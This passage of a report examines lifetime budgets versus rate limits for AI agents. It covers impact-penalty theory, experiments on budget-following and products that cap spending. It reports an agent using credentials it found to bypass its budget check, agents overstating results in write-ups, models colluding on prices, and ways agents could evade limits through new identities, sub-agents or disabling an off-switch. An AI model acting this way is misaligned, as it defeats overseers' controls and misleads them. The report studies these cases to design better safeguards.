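The stepwise baseline avoids interference and offsetting because it starts from the current state, including everything that has already happened. If the agent has warmed the laboratory by 9.9°C over 99 days, the baseline on day 100 includes that warming. The penalty applies only to the next 0.1°C, so the agent has no reason to undo the rest.

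*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the shops. Once the door is open, the baseline includes an open door, so the agent has no incentive to close it. In a more dangerous case, a self-driving car accelerates and then continues at a constant speed by default. If it does nothing, it drives through a red light, so the penalty gives it no reason to brake.

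Predicting delayed effects solves part of this problem. When an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. Software can predict what would happen if the agent did nothing further, compare this with what would have happened without the drop, and penalize the agent for the breakage immediately. But if the task requires the agent to open the door or accelerate, the agent may do so despite the penalty, and afterwards it still has no incentive to undo the effect.

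An agent needs some incentive to offset the effects of its own actions or it won't close the door, but the same incentive makes it put the vase back on the belt. One solution discussed alongside Krakovna's post is to reward the agent only while the task remains done. The agent would then lose its reward if it broke the vase, so the owner could use the inaction baseline and still get the door closed. If the owner can't change the reward this way, they could instead restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward.

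In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a baseline that restarts after a fixed number of steps, much like the window of a rate limit. The agent has a reason to close the door within the window, but not to reverse changes from long ago that people have since come to rely on. Changes can still add up from one window to the next.

They also describe a penalty that increases when the agent moves away from the baseline and decreases when it moves back. Without discounting, these changes add up to a penalty on the final distance alone. The owner can then penalize the agent at every step and still keep track of the total, but must still choose a baseline, which carries a risk of interference or offsetting.

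All baselines that involve doing nothing also have a problem when doing nothing causes harm. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stepwise penalty wouldn't discourage the car from spilling coffee on its seats, because the crash in the baseline would spill it anyway.

### Gaining power a little at a time

Relative reachability counts only losses, so it does not penalize an agent for gaining power. Turner's attainable-utility penalty also counts gains, partly to discourage agents from acquiring power. Researchers disagree about whether it also stops an agent from acquiring power gradually.

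Turner's post gives the agent a total impact budget, measured in multiples of some trivial act such as making one paperclip. Since the penalties for individual steps are added up, the agent gains nothing by dividing a power grab into small actions. Turner also noticed that the agent could exceed the budget by making new plans. Suppose no plan that presses a certain button more than five times is worthwhile. An agent that makes a new plan at every step might still press the button forever if the result it hopes for never comes. Turner therefore carries past penalties into each new plan. This running total resets at the end of a long period called an epoch, much as a per-session budget resets with each session. Turner acknowledges that an agent might delay an impact until after the epoch ends.

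A second weakness appears in *Conservative Agency*. An agent there can disable its off-switch now or one step later, before the switch takes effect. Disabling it now barely changes the agent's ability to achieve its goals compared with waiting one step, because the agent could still disable the switch then. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with an actual shutdown would give 250. Looking several steps ahead corrects this, because an agent that keeps waiting soon loses the chance to disable the switch.

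Looking ahead helps less if the opportunity stays open. Suppose an agent can gain control of a valuable resource in ten steps whenever it likes. Each step brings control only one step closer, so the penalty is about 1 per step and about 10 for the whole plan. The inequality for small steps still holds. Under the measure, the agent already counts as powerful before it starts, because it could easily gain control. A penalty on each step would not limit how many such plans the agent could complete, but a lifetime budget would.

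An agent might also avoid the penalty by building another agent. Naiff and Goel describe an argument by Stuart Armstrong that penalties on an agent's own abilities don't cover the abilities of a separate system it creates or a person it persuades to act for it. Turner's post proposes an extra check that penalises any action that doesn't make the agent's assigned goal more achievable than doing nothing would. Turner expected this to catch most such tricks if the check was applied to small enough actions, but offered no proof.

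In the comments on Vika's post, Turner thought that the simplest workable design would stop each AI from gaining much power for itself, without having to model the power of others. Koen Holtman, another researcher, thought that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when at least two parties with different goals interact, so researchers need models that include those parties. If Holtman is right, a limit on each agent's gains misses part of the danger, even if the running total of those gains never resets.

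## Experiments: what extra running time buys, and whether agents keep to a budget

An owner's concern about a growing total should depend partly on what the agent can do with more money. If the laboratory's purchasing agent has done all it can by the time it has spent $3,000, another year at $100 a day wastes money but achieves nothing more. If the agent would keep making progress, a rate limit only slows it down.

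To study the effect of extra running time, researchers usually let an agent work at its own pace and vary the total dollars or text tokens it may use. If the agent's pace is steady, a larger total means a longer run. A cleaner method would be to give identical agents the same daily allowance and stop them after different numbers of days.

### Long tasks with many steps

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts and finished the attack in three of them. A later version finished it in six out of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model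 to clear all cyberattack*.

The evidence on running time is the institute's finding that performance improved with more computing. The institute also thought further gains were likely, and its chart of steps completed against tokens used extends to 100 million tokens. The rise from three to six isn't evidence about longer runs, because the model changed. It could also be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

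Suppose an operator limits such an agent to 1 million tokens a day, and the agent uses all of them. It reaches 10 million tokens on day 10 and 100 million on day 100, so the limit delays whatever the agent achieves with the later tokens. A lifetime budget of 10 million tokens would permanently stop the same agent on day 10.

The chart's token axis is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase covers the same distance. If each tenfold increase also added the same number of steps, an agent would need until day 1,000 to repeat the gain it made between day 10 and day 100. Progress would continue, but it would soon be so slow that only a patient agent would wait for it. An agent with a daily discount factor of 0.999 would prefer a result on day 100 to one on day 10 only if the later result were worth at least about 9% more. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later result would have to be worth about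 two and a half times as much.

The attack simulation measures how much more an agent achieves with a larger total number of tokens. It doesn't test how an agent decides whether to wait for more tokens, because the agent can use its tokens one after another without waiting. The agent's progress after 10 million tokens may also understate what it could achieve with a budget of 10 million, because an agent that knew it had to stop there might work differently.

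### Doubling a research budget

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares runs that were meant to differ only in their total budget. In each run, a research agent tries to improve a weaker model. It can generate training data, train the weaker model on it and rewrite the harness that the model runs in, paying for these services from a fixed budget. Most runs had $500. Meng and colleagues repeated four of them with $1,000, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of software repairs and a test of command-line tasks.

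Three of the four scores rose. Astra's two gains were small, 7 more successes in 300 attempts and 5 more in 267. Opus 5 improved on software repairs, but on the command-line tasks it scored six percentage points lower while spending $869 instead of $440. With only one run per budget, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

None of the four runs used up its $1,000, so the budget didn't limit the agents. The six research agents also left money unspent in the $500 runs, using between 6.5% and 83% of their budgets across five runs each. Those built on OpenAI's models always ended their runs themselves. Further spending often went on things that didn't work. Meng and colleagues found that more heavily trained models scored lower than lightly trained ones in eight of ten comparisons.

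DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finished ahead of Astra overall and spent less ($1,096 against $1,343), but it took about twice as long. The two are different models, so the extra time may not explain the better result. The platform also didn't count the research agent's own thinking against the budget, so an agent could think for any length of time at no recorded cost. A dollar cap on the laboratory's payment card would likewise leave out the agent's computing if the owner pays for that separately.

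### Large budgets that bought little

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder research test run by Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a language-model training method that matched one from a recent paper they had never seen. They ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

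The test shows that an agent can spend a lot without getting near its goal. It didn't compare small budgets with large ones, so it doesn't show that another thousand dollars would have been useless. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results. If an owner grants a new budget after each review, a reviewer who relied on those write-ups might have renewed a project that was making little progress.

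A larger allowance can also fail to help because the agent doesn't use it well. In *Budget-aware tool-use enables effective agent scaling* (2025), Tengxiao Liu and colleagues gave search agents more tool calls, which are requests to outside software such as a search engine. The extra calls alone did not improve results, according to *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* by Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026). Large models used the calls better when the researchers also told them their total and remaining budget and added strategies for planning and checking the work.

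Extra running time therefore seems to help when a task breaks into many steps that the agent can mostly do, as in the network simulation. It helps much less when the agent lacks a good idea or can't tell which of its attempts is working. An owner can't assume that a slow agent will continue to gain little from extra time, because the tasks that benefit from it change with each new model.

### What a time horizon measures

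METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks that movement with a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes about half the time. Researchers measure a task's length by estimating how long it takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

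The 27 hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human. The agent's own running time can be much shorter or much longer. If comparing all the laboratory's supplier contracts would take a purchasing specialist 27 hours, an agent might do it in two hours with no cap, or in two months under a tight rate limit. A long time horizon therefore doesn't show that an agent can keep to a plan for 27 hours, let alone for months.

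The exact figures are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had to guess how long many of them take humans. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to include uncertainty in these human times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

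For someone setting a cap, the growth in time horizons matters more than their current length. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. An owner might choose a budget of $3,000 because they judge that no agent could do anything alarming with that much, but that could stop being true before the agent has spent it. Time horizons don't include the cost of each task, so the owner can't use them to work out how much to lower the cap, but their growth is a good reason to review the cap whenever the model changes.

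### A simulated year in business

Few tests follow an agent through months of decisions, even simulated months. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes one from the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agent manages stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Each model's published score is the average of five runs. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) listed 2,000 turns per run, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on the slide. A run of 2,000 turns works out to between five and six per simulated day.

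An agent running a vending business has reason to be patient, because stock bought today brings in money later and an honest supplier is worth keeping. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a competitive version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182.

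An agent that breaks a price agreement early may be impatient, since keeping to the agreement is profitable only if the agent values later profits enough. It may just as easily have planned to undercut rivals who had just raised their prices. The final balance doesn't show whether an agent was patient either, because it can reach the same balance by investing early and waiting or by making small profits every day. Researchers would have to read the records of its decisions to tell which it did.

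An agent also loses nothing by waiting through a simulated year, because the next day arrives when it ends its turn, and nobody switches it off or replaces it with a newer model in the meantime. The research runs in Meng and colleagues' study took real time, but even the slowest agent finished five runs in 45 hours. None of these experiments followed a language-model agent for years, so claims about what one would do with a decade of small allowances rest on theory.

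### Agents that forecast their own costs

An agent that keeps to a budget needs some idea of what it is about to spend. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this with five models on four kinds of task:

- **Sokoban**, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, with a cap of 2,500 tokens.
- **Search-R1**, questions that take several searches to answer, with a cap of 3,500 tokens.
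- **SWE-bench**, repairs to real software, with a cap of 160 turns.
- **Warehouse**, 24 simulated weeks of buying and storing stock, with limits on money, time and storage space.

Each model did 128 runs of each task, or 64 for the software repairs. Lin and colleagues first let the agent work without a budget constraint and recorded everything. They then replayed the record up to each turn, told the model how much it had used, and asked it to give a range for how much more it would use or declare the task impossible. They asked afterwards so that forecasting would not add to the task's measured usage.

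In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. The ranges they predicted seldom contained the true cost, with hit rates from 0% to 50%. Success rates on the tasks correlated only weakly with forecast quality (about 0.35).

The models were also slow to detect failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they typically began to rate it infeasible only in the last fifth of the budget. On the search questions, three of the five models almost never identified a failing run.

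Even late alarms were useful. Stopping a run when the model labeled the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while the success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose the laboratory's agent attempts $10 tasks from a $3,000 lifetime budget and a third of them fail. Without early stopping, it makes 300 attempts and succeeds at 200. If early stopping halves the cost of failures and lowers the success rate by three points, the agent makes 360 attempts and succeeds at about 229. Under a daily rate limit, the owner would get a similar gain, but the money wasted by a late alarm matters less because the allowance renews each day.

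Training improved forecasts of whether a task was feasible much more than forecasts of its remaining cost. After training on examples, the small model Qwen2.5-7B predicted feasibility correctly about 90% of the time, up from 25.5%. Its ranges for the remaining cost contained the true figure at most 47% of the time, even after further training by trial and error.

An owner can make a rough forecast without asking the agent, by assuming that spending will continue at its average rate so far. If an agent has spent $1,200 by day 10 of a 30-day task, it will need another $2,400 at that rate and will exceed a $3,000 budget. Lin and colleagues compared this kind of projection with the models' warehouse estimates. For money, the projection was often about as good as the models' estimates. The models did better mainly at predicting the use of storage space.

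These results concern foresight. An agent with poor foresight could still obey a budget by checking its balance before each purchase, but it can't reliably judge when to stop accepting new orders so that it can still pay for the ones it has accepted.

### Agents that are told to stay within a budget

Many operators simply state the budget in the prompt. Lamb and colleagues tested how well this works with two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. The main tasks came from AppWorld, in which an agent carries out a user's requests by writing code that operates simulated apps. The budget limited tokens, calls to the apps or steps (turns by the agent). After every turn, the agent read its total and remaining budget in plain language.

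Untrained models did badly. With 36 steps, the larger model finished 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. When nothing stopped a run at the limit, the larger model exceeded its token budget in more than half of its runs. Training that rewarded only success improved the results, but the agents still complied poorly with the budget, even though they saw their remaining budget at every turn.

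Lamb and colleagues then compared ten ways of making the training reward depend on the budget. The table shows four. For each budget, they found the method with the most successes within that budget. The last column gives each method's average shortfall from that best method over eight experiments.

| What happened when the agent went over budget in training | Average shortfall, percentage points |
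|---|---|
| Penalties for how often and how far it overspent | 2.9 |
| No reward, even if it finished the task | 3.3 |
| A fixed penalty, even if it finished the task | 6.0 |
| The run ended at the budget | 7.6 |

The fixed penalty generally produced the best compliance, but agents completed less, possibly because it made them hesitant near the limit. Ending the run at the budget was the weakest of the four methods, probably because the agent never experienced overspending and so couldn't learn from it. This suggests that developers could let an agent overspend in simulation and use the hard stop only when real money is at stake.

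The trained agents adapted to budgets they had not seen in training and to an unfamiliar set of personal-assistant tasks. The budget counted steps, and three of the budget-trained agents fit more calls into each step when they had fewer steps. They made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. An agent trained only on success made about one call per step. Combining calls was good behaviour here because the prompt had advised it. But if an owner caps the number of orders the laboratory's agent may place, the agent will probably place larger orders.

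No training method produced perfect compliance, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. They tested two sizes of one model family, mostly with a single training run for each method. Larger models may comply better, though *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models often exceeded tight token budgets. Telling an agent its budget helps it get more work out of the allowance, but the owner shouldn't rely on this to keep the agent within the limit.

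### Budgets enforced outside the agent

Ye and Tan propose a formal agreement that software enforces while the agent works. They write an agent contract as

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

Here I and O specify the inputs and the required outputs, and S lists the skills the agent may use. R sets a budget for each resource, T sets a time limit, Φ gives the criteria for success and Ψ lists the events that end the contract. R might allow 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 of other costs. If cᵢ(t) is the amount of resource i used by time t and bᵢ is its budget, the contract requires cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every resource, so an agent can't make up for too many calls by using fewer tokens.

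A contract starts as a draft and becomes active when someone sets it going and the resources are available. It ends in exactly one of four ways. It counts as fulfilled if the agent meets the success criteria in time, violated if the agent runs out of a resource first, expired if time runs out, and terminated if someone cancels it. The definition has a small flaw. An agent that uses exactly its budget satisfies the requirement above, but the rule for ending a contract counts cᵢ ≥ bᵢ as a violation, so anyone implementing it has to decide whether an agent may use its whole budget.

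When an agent hands work to other agents, their budgets can't add up to more than its own. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law. If the purchasing agent has $3,000 and creates ten helpers, the helpers share the $3,000.

In four experiments, Ye and Tan found that contracts cut token use by 90% in workflows where agents revise their work repeatedly. The variance of token use was 525 times lower, so the standard deviation was about 23 times lower. No delegated budget broke the conservation law, and changing the contract's mode produced a measurable tradeoff between quality and resource use. The 90% reduction depends heavily on how wasteful the agents were without a contract. Ye and Tan's motivating case is a pair of agents that ran up a $47,000 bill in a loop, and almost any limit would greatly improve on that. The lower variance is probably more useful to an owner, because costs that hardly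 change between runs are easier to plan for.

Each contract covers one task, and Ye and Tan describe language-model agents as typically created for a task and then discarded. The laboratory's agent, however, continues from one task to the next. Giving it a new contract every morning would act as a rate limit, as a per-session budget can. A lifetime budget would need a parent contract that covers all the daily contracts and never expires.

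Meng and colleagues' platform also enforces its budget from outside the agent. A central service checks the agent's permissions and remaining balance before each call and records the cost when the work is done. Once the budget is spent, the service blocks anything that would add to the cost and stops any training in progress. Parallel jobs could in principle still overrun the budget, because the service records costs only afterwards. The main runs didn't test this, since none of them exhausted its budget.

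In one run, Opus 5 did get around the budget. It found credentials in its workspace for the separately billed account that paid for its own thinking, and used them to send requests to about 14 models. It checked its balance before and after, which confirmed that the requests cost it nothing. A second AI agent monitoring the run reported this to the researchers, who stopped the run. By then Opus 5 had made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents.

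The sum is trivial, and Meng and colleagues excluded the run from their results. But the budget check worked as designed and still missed the spending, because the money went through an account the check didn't cover. A lifetime budget on the checked account would have missed it too. The laboratory's owner would need to make sure the agent can't reach a second card, an unpaid invoice account or a colleague's login.

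### A limit the agent can't see

The agents above could all find out how much they had used. Maass and Janzen (2026), in *Completion vs Optimality*, studied small learning programs, not language models, that couldn't. The programs learned by policy gradient, which means they tried actions and became more likely to repeat the well-rewarded ones.

One simulation followed a bricklayer's career for 49 yearly steps, ending at age 65. Each year the program divided the worker's time among seven activities and set how hard the worker would work. The best-paid activity also did the most damage to the body, and the damage never healed. The program received only a warning signal that stayed uninformative until the damage was well advanced. A career also ended early if the five-year average share of time spent on the main activity fell below 15%.

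| Version | Average age at the end of the career | Runs of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.8 | 20 |
| Training that continued past the point where a career would end, with a penalty | 24.7 | 20 |
| Time shares fixed in advance, only effort learned | 65 | 10 |

With ordinary training, all 2,000 test careers ended early because the worker had drifted away from bricklaying, while the damage was still low. The result is therefore weaker evidence about lifetime damage limits than it first seems. It does show that the program broke a limit it could neither observe nor easily infer, since it had no record of its recent time shares. Training it on whole careers made the problem worse, because the penalty pushed it to give up the main activity altogether. Taking the choice of time shares away from the program fixed the problem in every run.

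Effort is closer to a lifetime budget, because hard work early on uses up health that the worker can't get back. When the programs could choose only effort, eight of ten learned to work as hard as possible at the start and then decline. They settled on full effort at the start within the first 1% of training. In these runs, a measure of the body's condition fell from 1 to 0.52, compared with a final value of 0.79 under the best plan. A second simulation, of a 20-season basketball career, produced the same pattern with a smaller gap of 0.15. The two simulations share an engine, so they aren't independent tests.

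The best plan kept effort low from the first year. A yearly cap on effort would have pushed the programs towards this plan, although Maass and Janzen didn't try one. If an agent tends to use up its lifetime budget early, adding a rate limit might make the budget last.

### One episode, one total

These experiments differed a good deal in whether the agent could see its budget and in what stopped it from exceeding it, but not in the period over which researchers counted usage.

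| Study | What one budget or limit covered | Could the agent see its use? | What happened at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | one task | yes, in the replay | the run counted as a failure |
| Lamb and colleagues | one task | yes, every turn | nothing, when measuring compliance |
| Ye and Tan | one contract | yes, on request | software ended the contract |
| Meng and colleagues | one research run | yes, on request | software refused further calls |
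| Maass and Janzen | one career | no | the career ended |

Each study set a single budget at the start and did not replenish it during the episode. Lamb and colleagues leave budgets that change partway through a run to future work. None of these studies directly compares a rate limit with a lifetime budget, and such comparisons are scarce. We have some evidence of how agents behave as a fixed budget runs down, but know very little about whether they save, rush or plan differently when they expect a new allowance.

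Researchers could use a simulated business to test how agents respond to rate limits and cumulative budgets. They could give one group of agents $100 a day, a second group $3,000 in total and a third group both limits, then run all three for 90 simulated days with a steady flow of small orders and one tempting $5,000 project. The first group could afford the project only by finding a way to store its daily allowance, and the other two could never afford it without outside income. Telling only some agents when the test ends would help to distinguish patience from a habit of spending whatever is available.

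## Deployed systems: which limits are enforced and when the count resets

The experiments gave each agent one budget that never refilled, but companies that sell AI and cloud computing mostly set limits that reset with each new session, week or month. An agent that runs long enough therefore gets a new allowance many times.

### Docker's budget for one session

Docker makes tools for packaging and running software, including agents. Docker's *Budget* describes caps on the money, tokens or working time an agent uses. An agent has no cap unless its owner sets one. Usage accumulates across all the messages in a session and includes usage by sub-agents. When usage crosses a limit, the software stops the run and reports which limit was crossed. There is no button to continue, so the owner has to raise the cap in the settings file.

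Each session starts a new budget, and Docker says the budget isn't a lifetime quota. An owner who relaunches the agent every morning therefore has a daily limit.

The software checks the limits only between turns, so a run can exceed a limit by as much as the current turn uses. In Docker's example, a run with a limit of $0.0300 stops at $0.0312. A model with no listed price adds nothing to the dollar count, although the user sees a warning. The time limit counts only the time agents spend working, so a session with a 15-minute limit could stay open for weeks if its agents did little.

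### Why Anthropic added weekly limits

Subscribers to Anthropic's Claude pay a flat monthly price, so the company bears the cost of heavy use. Before August 2025, their usage limit reset every five hours. An agent that never stops can use all of the almost 34 five-hour windows in a week, while a person working office hours might use ten.

Tech.co's *New Rate Limit Introduced For Anthropic's Claude* reports that Anthropic added weekly limits from 28 August 2025 and kept its five-hour limit. Engadget's *Anthropic is rate limiting Claude Code* quotes the company as explaining that some people had been running Claude Code, its programming agent, "continuously in the background, 24/7." According to VentureBeat, Anthropic expected most subscribers to its largest plan at the time to get 240 to 480 hours a week with Sonnet 4 and 24 to 40 hours with the more expensive Opus 4. Since a week has 168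 hours, one agent could still run on Sonnet 4 without a break, but on Opus 4 it would have to stop after a day or two.

Anthropic still enforces both a five-hour limit and a weekly limit. It now starts the five-hour period with a subscriber's first message and resets the weekly limit at a fixed time assigned to each account. Some plans have a separate weekly limit for the Fable models. Ultra accounts that Anthropic has verified have no five-hour limit, so an agent using one can use the whole week's allowance in one burst.

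A subscriber who reaches a limit can wait for the reset or pay to continue. Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages* explains that with paid credits turned on, work continues at pay-as-you-go prices until the subscriber reaches a monthly spend limit or the credits run out. Waiting may not require a person, because recent versions of Claude Code can hold a session open and continue the interrupted task soon after the reset, according to ccclub's *Claude Code limits, explained*. The limit then pauses an unattended agent, which still gets 52 weekly allowances a year.

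### Monthly caps on spending

Developers who connect their own software to a model usually pay for each use. Anthropic caps this spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month, depending on an organisation's tier, though large customers can arrange to have no cap. Customers can also set a lower limit.

Anthropic's per-minute rate limits do more to protect its servers than to limit customers' spending. The lowest standard tier allows 400,000 output tokens a minute on several models. At $25 per million tokens, an agent using that full allowance would spend $10 a minute and reach the $500 cap in 50 minutes.

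An owner also has to check which spending a cap covers. Anthropic lets customers divide their account into workspaces with separate limits, but warns that a limit on the default workspace might not cover sessions of Managed Agents, its hosted service. The organisation-wide limit does cover them.

OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts from hard limits. An alert sends a message and lets requests continue. If the customer turns on a hard limit, OpenAI refuses requests once the month's spending reaches it, though a small amount of usage over the limit can get through before refusals begin. Service resumes the next month, or earlier if someone raises the limit.

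The meaning of OpenAI's limits has changed. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) welcomed a monthly project limit that was labeled as rejecting further requests. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a later complaint on the company's user forum, quotes a description of the monthly budget as a "soft" threshold that doesn't interrupt requests. An owner who set a limit and never checked it again could have lost the protection without noticing.

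In 2026 Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, began offering some customers monthly spending limits. When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses the project and stops its resources. The owner can reactivate the project by raising the limit.

Google Cloud introduced similar caps the same year. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap covers one service in one project and counts spending from the first of each month. An agent that uses both the Gemini models and Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs, needs two caps. If each is $100, the agent can spend $200 a month on the two services, plus whatever it spends on services that aren't eligible for a cap. heise online's *Google Cloud hits the brakes on AI costs* reports that the system pauses requests at the limit but leaves resources intact.

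Companies can also run their own spending controls. Anthropic offers a gateway, a program that sits between a company's developers and the model and can cap each developer's daily, weekly and monthly spending. A group's cap applies separately to each member, not to the group's total.

### Several limits at once

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* advises developers to apply several caps to the same agent. A limit on each cycle (one pass through the agent's loop of thinking and acting) catches a single runaway step. A limit on each task catches a task that repeats the loop too many times, and a daily limit catches heavy use that continues across tasks. Software outside the agent should check all of these limits before each call. It should slow the agent down as the day's spending approaches the limit, and stop any single session that runs out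 of control.

For the laboratory's agent, this might mean $2 a cycle, $20 a task and $100 a day. Those limits would catch most sudden faults early, but not an agent that wastes $90 every day, because the longest window AWS recommends here is a day.

The table puts the products and AWS's advice side by side. It also includes the laboratory agent's Stripe card.

| System | Quantity | Window | Reset event | Hard stop or warning |
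|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker agent budget | dollars, tokens or working time | session | new session | hard stop |
| Anthropic subscription, short limit | use of Claude | five hours | five hours after the first message | hard stop, unless paid credits are on |
| Anthropic subscription, weekly limit | use of Claude | week | fixed time for each account | hard stop, unless paid credits are on |
| Anthropic developer cap | an organisation's dollars | month | first of the month | hard stop |
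| Anthropic gateway | each developer's estimated dollars | day, week or month | midnight, Monday or the first | hard stop |
| OpenAI developer limit | dollars for an organisation or project | month | next monthly cycle | warning, or hard stop if turned on |
| AWS spend limit | a project's charges | month | new month | warnings, then hard stop |
| Google Cloud spend cap | cost of one service in one project | month | first of the month | hard stop |
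| AWS advice for agents | cost | cycle, task and day | next cycle, task or day | slowdown, then hard stop |
| Stripe card, daily limit | dollars spent on the card | day | next day | payment refused |
| Stripe card, all-time limit | dollars spent on the card | none | none | payment refused |

### Whether any product offers a lifetime budget

Stripe's all-time limit is the only one in the table that never resets. The same cards also offer daily limits, so the laboratory's owner could allow $100 a day and $3,000 in total on one card. The total covers only that card. It excludes the cost of running the agent's model, which is billed separately, and a second card would have its own limit.

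None of the AI and cloud products in the table enforces a spending total that never resets, but some come close:

- **A budget with fixed dates.** AWS (2025) lets customers create a single budget for, say, a three-month project. This is a cumulative budget, but the announcement mentions only alerts as spending approaches the limit, with no cutoff.
- **A cap of zero.** Anthropic's gateway restores a developer's access at the next reset unless the cap is $0. The only permanent limit it offers is therefore a complete block.
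- **Prepaid credit.** OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists a separate error for a customer with no credits left, and the remedy is to buy more. Waiting for the next month doesn't help. A balance that nobody tops up, with automatic payments turned off, works as a lifetime budget.

Today, prepaid credit is the most practical of these for an owner who wants a lifetime limit on model use. But it covers everything the organisation does on that account, so an owner with several agents would need a separate account for each or another way to divide the money.

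### Keeping one count through every restart

Suppose the laboratory's agent has spent $2,900 of a $3,000 lifetime budget when its server crashes in the middle of an order. After the restart, the software can enforce the budget only if it still has a record of the $2,900, identifies the restarted program as the same agent and accounts for the unfinished order.

The count has to be stored outside the agent, because a counter in the program's memory disappears in a crash and the agent could misread or change a total in its own notes. Anthropic's gateway records developers' spending in a separate database and checks it on every request.

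Even this database would need changes to support a lifetime budget. If the gateway can't reach the database within two seconds, by default it lets the request through, so that a database failure doesn't stop everyone's work. The company can have it refuse requests instead, which is safer for a lifetime budget because uncounted spending might never appear in the total. The gateway also deletes old spending records on a schedule. This doesn't affect a monthly cap, but for a lifetime budget the gateway would have to keep at least the running total.

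Agents that share a budget need a single record of spending. In an article on TokenOps, its system for controlling what agents spend, Microsoft describes a bug in an early test. A research agent and a second agent that summarised its findings shared a budget of $2. Each program kept its own counter, which started at zero, so together they could spend $4 without failing either check. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count to one shared ledger.

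**Identity.** A shared ledger also has to attribute spending to the right agent. In the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026), an engineer at Anthropic, points out that an agent that can choose the name it reports can escape any limit by changing its name each time it uses up an allowance. Malhotra's team sends each agent's outgoing requests through a separate program, which adds an identity that the agent can't edit. Jobs the agent starts inherit that identity.

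The label can include a session number, which helps people identify a misbehaving copy of an agent. A lifetime budget has to ignore that number, or it will restart with every session. The owner must also decide what counts as the same agent. If the laboratory replaces the model but keeps the notes and the task, giving the new model another $3,000 would defeat the purpose of the limit. Attaching the budget to the project avoids this decision, because the count continues whatever software does the work.

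**Reservation.** Setting money aside before each call prevents the overruns that late charges and simultaneous requests can cause. The procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate the most the action could cost and refuse it if that is more than the remaining balance.
2. Set the amount aside in the ledger, so that other copies of the agent can't spend it.
3. Record the true cost afterwards and release the difference.

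If the agent has $100 left and tries to order a $90 part with up to $15 of freight, the software refuses the order because the total could reach $105. If the part costs $60, the software sets aside $75, and another copy of the agent has only $25 available until the first order is complete.

TokenOps makes a similar worst-case estimate before each call to a model. An agent can't choose how long a response will be, but its software can set a maximum, so the highest possible cost is known beforehand. The strict version reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a short delay. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the ledger and updates the shared one after the call, which is faster but could let the same money be spent twice.

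After the crash in the middle of an order, the restarted agent may have no record of whether the payment went through, and if it tries again it could pay twice. Giving each order a unique number lets the payment system recognize the repeat. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. If a request has the same number as an order already settled, the system returns the earlier receipt and takes no more money.

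### How four designs handle budgets

Researchers have proposed several ways to build budgets into the systems that agents use for payments and permissions. The proposals differ in what they count and how sub-agents share the budget.

In APEX, an agent asks a server for data, receives a price and sends a payment request. The system refuses any single payment above $10 and any payment that would take the day's total above $100. In short scripted tests, these rules reduced total spending from $550 to $400.

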